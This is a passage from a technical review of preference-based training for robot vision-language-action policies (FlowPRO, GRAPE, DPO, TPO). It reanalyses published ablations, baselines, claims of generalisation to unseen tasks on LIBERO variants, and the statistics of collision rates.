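| π0.6*, as adapted by Wu and colleagues | 91.5% | 4.5 points | 2 to 7 |
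| FlowPRO | 96.0% | | |

FlowPRO's success rate is about 12 percentage points higher than DAgger's, but only about 7 of those points can be credited to the preference loss. The control, which copies the same corrections in better proportions, already gains the other 5. The remaining gain is still substantial, with failures falling from 10.75% of trials under the control to 4% under FlowPRO. FlowPRO also beats the control on every task with both base policies. Treating each task as a single observation, as in the earlier check on TPO, gives a p-value of about 0.002.

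The 5-point difference may not come entirely from the batch proportions. According to one appendix, DAgger's policy was retrained from scratch in each round, but according to the main text, every method started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. If the appendix is right, DAgger and the control also differed in their starting point.

There is a similar doubt about the remaining 7 points. A correction shows what to do from the position the operator rewound the robot to, but not from the positions the robot reached while failing. FlowPRO fills this gap with synthetic recovery movements. Each movement lasts one second, starting at a point on the failed path, curving smoothly to the corrected path and then following it. The policy learns both to copy these movements and to prefer them to the failed ones.

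It is unclear whether the control also copied the synthetic movements. Its formula could include them, but according to the text, the copying baselines discard failed trajectories. If the control was not trained on the synthetic movements, some of the 7 points come from extra recovery examples, which a policy can learn from without a preference loss. Training the control with and without these movements would test this.

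The other two baselines, TPO and π0.6*, beat the positive-only control by 2 and 2.25 points, while FlowPRO beats it by 6.75. All three use the same failures, so the benefit of using them depends on the method.

Neither baseline is quite the original method. The TPO baseline uses FlowPRO's loss, including its stabilising terms, but applies it to sums over whole trajectories, so it does not test the loss in the GRAPE paper. It is still a sensible way to test whether comparing individual steps works better, although memory limits forced the TPO version to skip some of the recorded states.

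π0.6*, from Physical Intelligence, normally learns to estimate how well a task is going and marks each movement as an improvement or not. It trains on both kinds and then asks for improvements when the robot runs. Wu and colleagues replaced the learned estimate with their own labels for good and bad trajectories. That keeps the data equal, but it removes the reward-learning part, so FlowPRO's 4.5-point lead is not a lead over a full reward-based method.

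### Which part of the loss helps

An *ablation* removes one component of a method at a time. Wu and colleagues ran one on packing cosmetics, after a single round of training. Their loss is built from a quantity $r_a$ that measures how much better the policy has become at reproducing an action $a$ than the frozen reference policy:

$$r_a=\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(a)-\ell_\theta(a)\big)$$

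Here $\ell$ is the squared error in predicting the velocities that turn noise into that action. The full loss for a better action $a^w$ and a worse one $a^l$, with $r^w$ and $r^l$ as their values of $r_a$, has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\ell_\theta(a^w)}_{\text{copying}}+\frac13\Big[\underbrace{-\log\sigma(r^w-r^l)}_{\text{contrast}}\ \underbrace{-\,\tfrac12\sum_{a\in\{a^w,a^l\}}\log\big(\sigma(r_a)\,\sigma(-r_a)\big)}_{\text{anchor}}\Big]$$

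The contrast term is the DPO loss. The anchor term is smallest when both values of $r_a$ are zero, so it keeps the policy near the reference. Suppose $r^w$ falls to −100 and $r^l$ to −110. The policy is now much less likely to produce the good action, but the contrast term is almost zero, which is a near-perfect DPO loss. The anchor term grows from about 1.4 to 105, so the full loss strongly discourages this outcome.

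Each version had 100 trials from familiar starting positions and 100 from regions that the demonstrations never covered.

| Version | Copying | Contrast | Anchor | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | yes | yes | yes | 94% | 91% |
| Without copying | no | yes | yes | 88% | 81% |
| Copying alone | yes | no | no | 90% | 75% |
| Copying and DPO | yes | yes | no | 87% | 70% |
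| Plain DPO | no | yes | no | 13% | 5% |

From familiar positions, the full loss scores 4 points higher than copying alone, a difference that could easily be chance (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.4). From new positions, it scores 16 points higher (p ≈ 0.005), so most of the benefit on this task came in situations the demonstrations did not cover. Copying alone may also be a cleaner control than DAgger-Buffered, because its formula uses the same good actions as the full loss, apparently including the synthetic ones.

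Plain DPO nearly destroyed the policy. During training, $r^w$ fell to the order of −100 while the gap between the good and bad actions stayed positive, the weakness described in the first section. Adding the copying term brought success back to 87% and 70%, slightly below copying alone. The contrast improved on copying alone only when the anchor was also present.

The ablation does not test copying with the anchor but without the contrast. The anchor could help by itself, because it stops a policy that trains on a few dozen corrections from drifting too far. Without that test, the 16 points can't be divided between the anchor and the contrast, so it is unclear how much the robot gained from learning what *not* to do. Wu and colleagues also report repeated training runs only for their main comparison, not for the ablation.

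### DPO and TPO in other groups' hands

The results below come from groups that used the method only as a baseline for their own proposals. These groups had less reason than the method's inventors to make it work, and most of them also changed it.

| Study and setting | Method as the group ran it | Comparison policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, OpenVLA, four simulated tasks | DPO, with noise added to actions to make the worse ones | Base, 40.5% | 37.0% |
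| Same | TPO, with samples labelled by when the operator took over | Base, 40.5% | 41.5% |
| Same group, π0-FAST, making coffee in simulation | TPO | Base, 68% | 48% |
| Same group, π0-FAST, stacking blocks in simulation | TPO | Base, 64% | 52% |
| Same group, OpenVLA, real block insertion | TPO | Base, 31% | 45% |
| Yan and colleagues, π0, LIBERO | DPO with copying and a penalty for drifting | Base, 56.2% | 58.7% |
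| Wu and colleagues, π0 and π0.5, real tasks | TPO with copying and the anchor | Positive-only control, 89.25% | 91.25% |

Chance could explain several of these differences. If Xia and colleagues ran 50 trials per simulated task, as their percentages suggest, the base policy succeeded in 81 of 200 trials, DPO in 74 and TPO in 83. The drop with π0-FAST is harder to attribute to chance. Under the same assumption, successes fell from 66 to 50 out of 100, with a p-value of about 0.03.

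Xia and colleagues built their DPO baseline in a way that put it at a disadvantage. They added random noise to the base policy's predicted actions and used the results as the worse half of each pair. The policy learned to avoid random disturbances instead of the mistakes it actually makes, and Xia and colleagues blame this for the poor result. Their experiment is evidence against using artificial failures as training data, but it provides little evidence about how DPO performs with real ones.

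KTO, which labels single actions as good or bad and needs no pairs, came closer than TPO to the method of Xia and colleagues. They report KTO's average success rate as 43.5%, but the four rates in their table average 44.5%, so their method leads KTO by 3.5 points, not 4.5. The two methods use the same kind of loss. Xia and colleagues' method leads TPO by 6.5 points in simulation. Giving up pairs may account for 3 of those points and the new weighting scheme for the other 3.5.

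The DPO baseline in *RedFlow* learned from real failures, but its pairs were only loosely matched. Yan and colleagues paired each poor movement with a good one from the most similar situation they could find, judging similarity by the robot's pose and estimated progress. The two movements came with different camera images, whereas the DPO formula compares two actions in the same situation. With 2,000 simulated trials per policy, the 2.5-point gain has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 5.6.

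*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), which copies every recorded movement but gives better ones more weight, reached 62.3% on the same data. Two reward-based methods, which learn to predict future reward, reached 59.5% and 60.8%. AWR scored 3.7 points higher than DPO, with an interval from about 0.6 to 6.7, but each method had only one training run.

Even AWR may not have performed as well as it could. If the progress estimates lie between 0 and 1, the chosen setting weighted the best movement little more than twice as heavily as the worst, so AWR copied good and bad movements almost equally. Yan and colleagues gave the methods equal training time but may not have tuned them equally. They adjusted several settings of their own method for the longest tasks, but list one set of DPO settings for all four suites.

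DPO's poor record may reflect both a real weakness and neglect. The collapse of plain DPO in the FlowPRO ablation looks like a real weakness, because the mathematics predicts it and the training curves show it. Fan and colleagues saw a milder form when they trained π0.5 for safety. With $\beta$ at 500 or 1,000, the errors on good and bad behaviour both rose, so they chose 200. Their loss also had a copying term. A group that ran DPO once, without such a term or a search for a suitable $\beta$, could easily get a bad result that a more careful group would avoid.

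The evidence on TPO conflicts. In the same group's tests, it added 14 points on a real robot with one base policy and removed 16 points in simulation with another. Perhaps settings that suited OpenVLA did not suit π0-FAST. That would partly explain the loss, but needing a new search for settings with every base policy would also make TPO less useful. The good TPO result in FlowPRO doesn't resolve the conflict, because that version had the anchor.

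These reruns support avoiding the bare DPO loss on flow-matching policies, but they don't support a ranking of the stabilised versions. Those versions mostly differ by a few points, and in each study the best result comes from the method the study proposes. A fairer test would try the same number of settings for every method, choose among them using starting positions not used in the final evaluation, and report the spread of results as well as the best one. If a method did badly at nearly all settings, the problem would be the method rather than its tuning.

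### Better imitation as a competitor

Changing how a policy copies demonstrations can matter more than any preference loss. OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 recipe from Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang, still learns by imitation, but it predicts short sequences of continuous movements, while OpenVLA predicts one coded value at a time. Fan and colleagues tested both on LIBERO under the same protocol, with 800 episodes each. OpenVLA scored 69.4% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.8%.

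That is a difference of 28 points. On the same four suites, GRAPE added 5.5 points to OpenVLA, and Liu's DPO added about 10. Changing the imitation recipe would therefore be a better first step for raising OpenVLA's LIBERO score. The two policies that Fan and colleagues list as trained by reinforcement learning scored 93.0% and 97.1%, no better than the best policies trained by imitation.

The amount of demonstration data matters too. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned their base policy on 58 demonstrations for each of three suites and 208 for the fourth, although LIBERO supplies 500 per suite. Their π0 base scored 56.2%, while the π0 that Fan and colleagues tested scored 93.9%. The protocols differ, but probably not by enough to explain a 38-point gap. A deliberately weak base is reasonable for studying how a policy learns from its failures, but it does not show how much the method would improve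 a policy that someone would deploy.

A strong base policy leaves little room to improve the success rate. Liu's DPO-trained π0.5 only matched its base policy in the same test setup. Fan and colleagues trained theirs for safety instead, using 607 pairs of trials in which both trials completed the task but only one obeyed the benchmark's safety rules. They also trained several imitation baselines on the same pool of trials and tested each policy on the same 200 starting positions.

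| π0.5 on LIBERO's Spatial suite | Success | Trials without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Copying random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Copying random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Copying safe successes, with extra weight on two difficult tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| DPO, pairs drawn evenly from the whole pool | 98.5% | 87.5% |
| DPO, pairs balanced across tasks (mean of three runs) | 98.7% | 90.8% |

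Preference training improved safety by 5.8 points over the base policy, with a small drop in success. The best copying baseline achieved about half of that improvement. DPO's remaining lead of 2.8 points has a rough 95% interval from 2 points worse to 8 points better, and the weakest of its three runs, at 88.5%, barely beat the copying baseline. How the pairs were sampled mattered as much as the loss, since DPO with evenly drawn pairs did slightly worse than the best copying baseline. DPO with balanced sampling also trained for twice as many steps, so balancing may not be the only reason it did better. Three runs of the best copying baseline, tuned with similar effort, would make the comparison much stronger.

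Difficult real-robot tasks leave more room for improvement. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), a report from the Tencent laboratory that also worked on FlowPRO, applies FlowPRO's loss to a newer base policy. FlowPRO succeeded 99% of the time at inserting bottles into a holder, 99% at capping a pen and 98% at plugging in a USB device. DAgger reached 93%, 88% and 86%, and π0.6* reached 95% on each task. On average, FlowPRO led DAgger by about 10 percentage points and π0.6* by about 4.

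This time the researchers left out the positive-only control with matched batches. In the original study, 57% of the lead over DAgger remained after that control. If the same share held here, the preference loss would account for about 5.5 of the 10 points, and better use of the corrections would account for the rest.

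## What counts as an unseen task

Preference training might improve a robot's performance only on tasks it practised, or also on tasks it has never encountered. Papers that claim the wider benefit usually test their policies on "unseen" tasks. Some of these tests change only the tablecloth, while others require a movement the robot never learned. It also matters which stage of training the task was missing from.

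### What changes, and for which stage of training

| What changes | Example | What the policy must do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Background | A grey background instead of a white one | Nothing, if it still finds the object |
| Wording | "Grab the mug" instead of "pick up the mug" | Nothing |
| Object | A drink can instead of a carrot | Recognise it, and perhaps grip it differently |
| Size or shape | A carrot at half its usual size | Adjust the grip |
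| Starting position | A peg in another place | Follow a different path |
| Action | Folding a towel | Make a new kind of movement |
| Task | A different target in a familiar scene | Obey the instruction instead of repeating a habit |

A policy can often pass the background and wording tests by repeating a movement it has already learned. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives this as the reason several policies performed well with reworded instructions and altered objects, neither of which required the arm to follow a new path.

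A VLA usually goes through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and a task can be new to one stage but familiar from another. The base policy and the aligned policy share the first two stages, so overlap between the test tasks and the data from those stages makes the test easier for both. Overlap with the preference data is more serious because only the aligned policy has trained on those tasks, so its gain combines transfer with the effect of that training. A positive-only control would help because it trains on the same new attempts.

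Pretraining datasets are so large that "unseen" usually means only that something was absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, a drink can missing from the data used to fine-tune OpenVLA may still have appeared in its pretraining data.

### Possible overlap in GRAPE

The 58.20% gain in the GRAPE abstract is based partly on 26 real-robot tasks in five categories. We calculated the p-values below with Fisher's test.

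| Category | What changed | Tasks | OpenVLA-SFT | GRAPE | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Background and clutter | 8 | 28/80 | 44/80 | 0.02 |
| Subject | The object to pick up | 4 | 10/40 | 21/40 | 0.02 |
| Action | Buttons, knocking over, folding | 7 | 17/70 | 25/70 | 0.20 |
| Semantics | Wording | 4 | 18/40 | 20/40 | 0.82 |
| Language grounding | "Left" and "right" | 3 | 6/30 | 14/30 | 0.05 |

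All four in-domain tasks consist of picking up an item and putting it in a bowl. But the fine-tuning demonstrations also included pressing buttons and knocking things down, which make up five of the seven "action" tasks. Towel folding is the only action missing from the demonstrations that Zhang and colleagues describe. GRAPE folded a towel in 5 of 20 trials, and the step-by-step DPO version did so in 3.

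The preference data covered 15 tasks: ten of picking and placing, three of pressing a button and two of knocking something over. The action test also has three button tasks and two knock-down tasks, but Zhang and colleagues do not say whether these are the same five. Only four tasks were in-domain, so at least 11 of the 15 preference tasks were either test tasks or tasks that the evaluation never used.

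The paper's example cost function is another hint of overlap. It is for putting a grape in a black bowl, the same task used in two visual tests and one wording test. The example may be only an illustration, so it is unclear whether GRAPE was trained on some of its "unseen" tests. A list of the 15 tasks would settle this.

The same question arises in Simpler-Env, where the preference data seem to cover 12 tasks besides the four in-domain ones. The 80 attempts could also come from four tasks attempted five times in each of four rounds. But Zhang and colleagues report only three rounds, and their main results match those from the first round.

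Even without any overlap, some of the simulated tests mostly repeat the in-domain result. The eight "size and shape" tasks use only two objects, a carrot and a spoon. Success rose by an average of 19.5 points with the altered carrots and 5 points with the altered spoons, compared with 18 and 6 points with the original objects. The alterations did not make the tasks harder for the base policy, which succeeded in 29.5% of these trials and 29% of those with the original objects. Rewording the instructions did not change the base policy's average success rate either, which stayed at 28%.

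On the real robot, the unseen tasks were harder than the in-domain ones. With GRAPE, success on unseen tasks rose by about three quarters as many points as on in-domain tasks, so much of the improvement carried over, provided that the policy had not practised the test tasks. The gap between in-domain and unseen tasks went from about 15 points to about 20, an increase that could easily be due to chance. GRAPE's policy was better at unseen tasks because it was better overall, and there is no sign that it had become less sensitive to changes in the task.

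### Practice in the altered scene

Xia and colleagues describe one of their simulated experiments as generalisation to novel tasks, although they trained each policy partly on data from the scene in which they tested it. They altered the original scenes by moving a peg, changing a background from white to grey, or giving red blocks a wood-grain texture. For each altered scene, they trained on 20 attempts with human corrections collected in that scene and 20 demonstrations of the original task.

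This measures *adaptation*, or how much a policy improves in a new setting after a little practice there. That is useful to know when installing a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Adaptation differs from transfer, which is success in a new setting without any practice.

Adaptation raised success modestly, from 12% to 26% with the moved peg, from 42% to 46% with the new background, and from 10% to 12% with the new texture. If each scene had 50 trials, as the even percentages suggest, total successes rose from 32 to 42 out of 150 (p ≈ 0.23). The more interesting result is that the new method also raised average success on the original tasks, from 39.3% to 45.3%, while a policy that copied the same recordings fell to 30.7%, a sign of forgetting.

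The real-robot version might test transfer. In the three altered block-insertion setups, successes rose from 12 to 28 out of 60 (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.004). It is unclear where the operator collected the 20 corrected attempts. If they all came from the usual setup, this is better evidence of transfer than anything in the simulated experiment, but if some came from the altered setups, it is again adaptation.

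Wu and colleagues claim less. They tested FlowPRO on a single two-armed platform and leave mobile robots and dexterous hands to future work.

### Benchmarks that alter LIBERO

Because LIBERO's standard protocol trains and tests on the same tasks, three groups have built altered versions of it.

| | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-MOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Object appearance, positions, wording, task, background | Layout, camera, robot's starting pose, wording, lighting, background, image noise | 22 disturbances to images, instructions, pose readings, movements or the scene |
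| Amount of testing | 50 trials per task | 10,030 variants, one trial each | 13,200 altered and 200 normal trials per policy |
| Example of a result | Above 90% to 0% | OpenVLA-OFT, 97.1% to 69.6% | π0.5, 97.0% to 62.7% |
| Includes new goals | Yes, in one category | No | No |

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 in *LIBERO-PRO*. The drops in success rate from above 90% to 0% came mainly from moving objects or changing the task, while changes in appearance and wording lowered success less. With the objects moved, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of trials on the Goal suite, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

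Some individual trials show how policies failed. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, a policy told to pick up the dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the policy reached for the empty spot. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. In another test, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

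LIBERO's training data make this behaviour easy to learn. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* explains that the image nearly determines the instruction, so the conditional entropy $H(\ell\mid v)$ of the instruction $\ell$ given the image $v$ is very small. A policy can therefore copy the demonstrations accurately without using the instruction.

The original 0% figures warrant some caution, especially for changed tasks. As printed, the LIBERO-PRO formula for a changed task replaces the goal but keeps the old instruction, so a policy that follows the instruction would fail. This may be a notation error. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) later reported a corrected evaluation in which the policy receives the changed instruction.

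*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of change. Benchmarks that share a label can still differ in difficulty. According to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, LIBERO-PRO rewords an instruction by swapping one verb for another, while LIBERO-Plus may describe a plate as a flat surface for holding food.

OpenVLA, the base policy in the GRAPE study, scored 76.5% on the standard tasks and 15.6% on LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA-OFT scored 93.3% with new backgrounds but only 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose. Fei and colleagues also gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed. When they named a different object in the same scene and changed the goal to match, the success rate dropped almost to zero, because the policy tended to reach for the original object.

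Rewording an instruction does not test a policy that ignores its instructions. The base policy in GRAPE's simulated wording tests may be one of these, since its average did not change, but nobody has checked by giving it a blank instruction.

The newest benchmark complicates the idea that these policies ignore language. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the original instruction and added a single distracting clause. OpenVLA-OFT, which can complete some tasks without any instruction, retained only 0.5% of its normal success rate, while five of the seven policies tested retained 60% or more.

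LIBERO-MOR measures robustness on 40 known tasks, not performance on new ones, because Chen and colleagues keep every goal and success check unchanged. Each altered trial has a matching normal trial with the same task and starting state. Across all disturbances, the seven policies' success rates fell from between 79% and 97% to between 40% and 63%. Blocking part of the image reduced success the most on average.

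Scores on these benchmarks also depend on whether the policy was trained on the changes being tested. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful attempts in altered scenes, which raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the fine-tuning had included camera changes. *Libra-VLA* (2026) also reports 79.5%, for a policy trained only on standard LIBERO. That policy reached 82.3% after training on the altered scenes. The two 79.5% scores would rank equally, but only the one from *Libra-VLA* measures transfer from the standard tasks.

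Results on LIBERO-Plus are uneven. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success after fine-tuning on the official demonstrations, 2.1 points above π0.5, but 58.4% when the layout changes. A policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026), trained only on the standard suites, scored 80.4% on the easiest of five difficulty levels and 53.3% on the hardest.

There appears to be no published score for a preference-aligned policy on LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus or LIBERO-MOR. The closest evidence is from RIPT-VLA, a policy trained partly by trial and error. It scored 97.5% on the standard tasks, slightly above OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1%, but 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. These results don't predict how DPO or TPO would do, because the training method is different, but they show why a gain on standard LIBERO can't be taken as evidence of a gain on altered scenes. Groups that have already aligned a policy on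 LIBERO could test both it and its base policy on LIBERO-Plus without further training.

### Why the number of objects matters more than the number of trials

A claim about new objects extends to objects that nobody tested. The tested objects are a sample of the objects the claim covers, and running more trials with each one does not make that sample larger.

GRAPE's simulated test of unseen objects used three drink cans, with 50 trials per can for each policy. Success changed by −6 points for the Coke can, +12 for the Pepsi can and +18 for the Sprite can, an average gain of 8 points. If the 150 trials are the sample, a 95% interval for the gain runs from about −3 to 19 points. If the cans are the sample, the interval is

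$$\bar g\pm t_{K-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt K}=8\pm 4.30\times\frac{12.5}{\sqrt 3}=8\pm 31$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gain, $K$ the number of objects, $s$ the standard deviation of the gain between objects, and $t_{K-1}$ a multiplier that is large when there are few objects. The interval runs from −23 to 39 points. Even this treats the cans as a random sample of new objects, although three soft-drink cans closely resemble one another and tell us little about a sponge or a wine glass.

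The next table shows the tradeoff between the number of objects and the number of trials. I calculated it for a success rate near 50% and a true gain that varies between objects with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly the spread between GRAPE's gains on the carrot and spoon.

| Objects | Trials per object | Trials per policy | Typical 95% margin for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 200 | ±23 points |
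| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | ±16 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±11 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | ±5 points |

Testing twenty objects ten times each estimates success on unseen objects with a narrower margin of error than testing four objects a thousand times each, and it takes a twentieth as many trials. The GRAPE study tested a real robot on only four unseen-object tasks, so the rise from 10 to 21 successes is good evidence of improvement on those tasks but weak evidence of improvement on unseen objects in general.

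Small object samples are also common in related work. Of the 40 papers in Abuelsamen's survey of robot hands that give the number of unseen objects tested, half used ten or fewer. Abuelsamen proposes 20 objects with five trials each as a first screen, and 93 objects for a ten-point claim.

LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, but they all derive from the same 40 tasks. They can support a precise claim about new camera positions or lighting in those tasks. For a claim about new household tasks, the sample is at most 40, and none of those tasks is new to a policy fine-tuned on LIBERO, because the policy has already trained on them.

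### A split that would support the claim

Suppose a group wants to show that preference training helps a robot pick up new household objects. The test could work as follows:

1. Define the set of objects, for example kitchen items that fit in the gripper and weigh less than 500 grams. Collect at least 70 of them without regard to how easy they look.
2. Draw 50 at random for the test and lock them away before recording anything. The remaining objects supply all the demonstrations, preference pairs and trials for choosing settings.
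3. Publish the list of objects and tasks that the policy met in supervised fine-tuning and in preference training. Search the pretraining data for the test objects where possible, and report the matches.
4. Run the base policy, a positive-only control and the aligned policy on every test object from matched starting positions. Run them on familiar objects in the same session.
5. Put at least two objects in each scene and vary which one the instruction names, so that a policy that ignores the words will often fail.
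6. Report the gain for each object, and calculate the interval by resampling whole objects instead of single trials.

The familiar objects in step 4 let evaluators distinguish two claims. If the aligned policy gains ten points on both familiar and new objects, its improvement transfers. The results show that it also handles novelty better only if the performance gap between familiar and new objects shrinks.

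Other kinds of change need to be tested the same way, by sampling positions, phrasings or tasks. It is best to vary one thing at a time before combining them, because Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes hurt performance more than their separate effects would predict.

With four trials per object, each policy would need 200 trials on new objects, and the margin of error for a gain would be about ±10 points under the table's assumptions. Three policies would take 600 trials, or ten hours at one minute each, plus the time for the familiar objects. A group that can run GRAPE's 300 trials for each of four policies could easily run these. Most of the extra work would be finding 70 objects and keeping 50 of them out of training.

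## What collision rates and other safety measures count

An ordinary success rate doesn't count what a robot hits on the way to its goal, so some groups also train policies on safety preferences and report a collision rate. This rate is harder to interpret than a success rate because each paper uses its own definition of a collision, and a policy can lower its rate either by steering around obstacles or by never getting near them.

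### What a collision rate leaves out

A collision rate is the share of trials with at least one collision. A trial in which the gripper brushes a napkin counts the same as one in which the arm slams a bottle into a shelf or hits the shelf ten times. The rate leaves out how hard the contact was, what the robot hit and how many times it made contact in a trial.

Whether an episode counts as having a collision depends on how the software detects contact. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) compares two detection methods for six simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. The stricter method registers a contact whenever an obstacle shortens a commanded movement. A common shortcut registers one only when the agent tries to go forward and hardly moves. Because the simulator lets agents slide along walls, the shortcut missed 78% to 88% of the episodes in which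 the stricter method found contact. For one agent, the share of successful episodes with a contact was 41.7% by the stricter method and 6.4% by the shortcut. These agents navigate rather than handle objects, but a similar gap is possible in a paper about robot arms that doesn't define a collision.

Collision results also depend on whether a study counts time in contact or separate contacts. Pham and colleagues added a safety layer that blocks risky forward steps. For one agent, it cut the number of time steps in contact by 98%, from about 300 per episode to 6. The number of separate contacts rose by about 60%, from 3.6 to 5.8, because the layer broke up long presses against an obstacle into several short touches.

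A collision rate also mixes how carefully a robot passes an obstacle with how often it gets there:

$$P(\text{collision})=P(\text{near an obstacle})\times P(\text{collision}\mid\text{near an obstacle})$$

Suppose one policy reaches the obstacle in 80 of 100 trials and hits it in 20. A second policy drops the object early in most of its 100 trials, so it reaches the obstacle in only 40 and hits it in 16. The second policy has the lower collision rate, 16% compared with 20%, but it hits the obstacle on 40% of its approaches, compared with 25% for the first.

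Failing can also make a robot look less safe. Fan and colleagues scored 18,000 simulated episodes against a set of safety rules and found that 58% of failed episodes broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. A robot that fumbles a task tends to push objects around. They also checked whether any policy looked safe by doing nothing. Episodes in which the robot touched nothing made up at most 7.2% of any policy's episodes on any suite, and usually there were none. Since failure can raise or lower the collision rate, readers need separate collision counts for successful and failed trials.

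### GRAPE's safety table

Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions of GRAPE for three objectives and compared each with the fine-tuned baseline.

| Policy | Real collisions | Real success | Simulated collisions | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-SFT | 53.33% | 34.61% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| GRAPE for task completion | 38.60% | 58.46% | 59.5% | 42.5% |
| GRAPE for efficiency | 58.45% | 51.67% | 57.5% | 38.5% |
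| GRAPE for safety | 29.84% | 54.31% | 46.0% | 37.0% |

On the real robot, the safety version's collision rate was 23.5 points lower than the baseline's. The version trained only for task completion was 14.7 points lower than the baseline, so about 15 of the 23.5 points came without a safety objective. A policy that grasps properly and moves straight to its target probably hits fewer things. In simulation, training for completion accounts for 7 points of the 20.5-point reduction.

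The fairest comparison for the safety version is the completion version, because both went through the same kind of preference training. The safety version's collision rate was lower by 8.8 percentage points on the real robot and 13.5 in simulation, a relative reduction of 22.7% in each case. The 37.44% reduction in the abstract is instead the average of the real-robot and simulation reductions against the baseline. The safety version also had a lower success rate than the completion version, by 4.2 points on the real robot and 5.5 in simulation. Some of the drop in collisions may therefore come from trials in which the arm never got far enough to hit anything.

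The simulated success rates match the averages over the four in-domain tasks, which had 50 trials each, so each policy was probably tested in 200 trials. If so, the baseline collided in 133 trials, the completion version in 119 and the safety version in 92. The safety version's collision rate is 13.5 points lower than the completion version's, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 23 points (z-test, p ≈ 0.007). This is reasonable evidence that the safety version collides less in these scenes, although it comes from only one training run of each version. The completion version's rate is 7 points lower than the baseline's, but that difference could be chance.

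It is less clear what the simulated robot collided with. The scenes contain an item to move and a place to put it, such as a carrot and a plate, and the robot must touch the item. Zhang and colleagues describe safety as fewer collisions between the robot and objects, but do not say which contacts count. In a scene with no separate obstacle, a collision rate of 66.5% might reflect contact with the table or sink, or clumsy grasps.

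The number of real-robot trials isn't reported and can't be worked out from the percentages. With fewer than 800 trials, a rate of 53.33% requires the number of trials to be a multiple of 15, but no such multiple also gives 29.84% and 38.60%. The three policies may have had different numbers of trials, or the figures may be averages over groups of different sizes. These trials are also not the 300 per policy from the main experiment, where the baseline and GRAPE succeeded 32.3% and 50.3% of the time. The interval for the 8.8-point gap would run from 4 points worse to 22 points better if each policy had 100 trials, and from 1 to 16 points better if each had 300.

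The two rates also don't show in what share of trials the robot finished the task without a collision. If both rates cover the same trials, that share is at least the success rate minus the collision rate and at most the success rate. On the real robot, it is between 24% and 54% for the safety version and between 20% and 58% for the completion version, so either version could have delivered more objects without a collision. Publishing the number of trials in each combination of success and collision would settle this without further testing.

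### The distance-based cost behind the labels

The labels for the safety version come from cost functions that a language model wrote. In the paper's example, the cost while the robot carries an object is

$$C=\sum_{\text{obstacles}}\max\big(0,\ 0.1-\lVert e-o\rVert\big)$$

where $e$ is the position of the gripper and $o$ a point marked on the obstacle. If the unit is metres, the cost is zero beyond 10 cm and grows as the gripper gets closer, reaching 0.04 at a distance of 6 cm. Other functions add a cost of 1 if the gripper approaches an object from below its centre.

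These functions measure closeness to a point and do not detect contact. They penalize a gripper that passes 6 cm from a narrow bottle without touching it, but not an elbow that sweeps the bottle off the table or a carried box that hits it while the gripper stays 11 cm away. Teaching a robot to keep its distance is sensible, but a collision rate measures something different.

Two details in the paper are hard to reconcile with the results. Zhang and colleagues write that they lowered the threshold for collision costs to emphasise safety. In the printed function, the threshold is the required clearance, so lowering it from 10 cm to 5 cm would relax the rule, though they may mean a separate limit on the cost. The printed scoring formula also gives collision costs almost no weight, as noted earlier. If the safety version used that formula, closeness to obstacles could hardly have affected which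 attempts it was trained to prefer.

Zhang and colleagues also show one task in which the robot must put a white box into a black pot behind an obstacle. The baseline failed, the completion version delivered the box but hit the obstacle, and the safety version went around it. A safety objective should produce this behaviour, but results for many such tasks would have been much stronger evidence than the rates for carrots and plates.

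### When collisions are rare

GRAPE's policies collided so often that a few hundred trials can show a change in the collision rate. A robot that people would accept in a kitchen would have to collide far less often, and such a small sample would then be nearly useless for detecting a change.

Suppose that a policy has no collisions in $n$ independent trials. If its true collision rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

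$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 20 trials, the exact answer is 13.9% and the *3/n rule* gives 15%. A robot that had no collisions in 20 trials could therefore still collide in one trial out of seven. Showing that its collision rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a collision, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The rule assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the robot will work, so 300 collision-free trials on an empty table are weak evidence about its collision rate on a crowded one.

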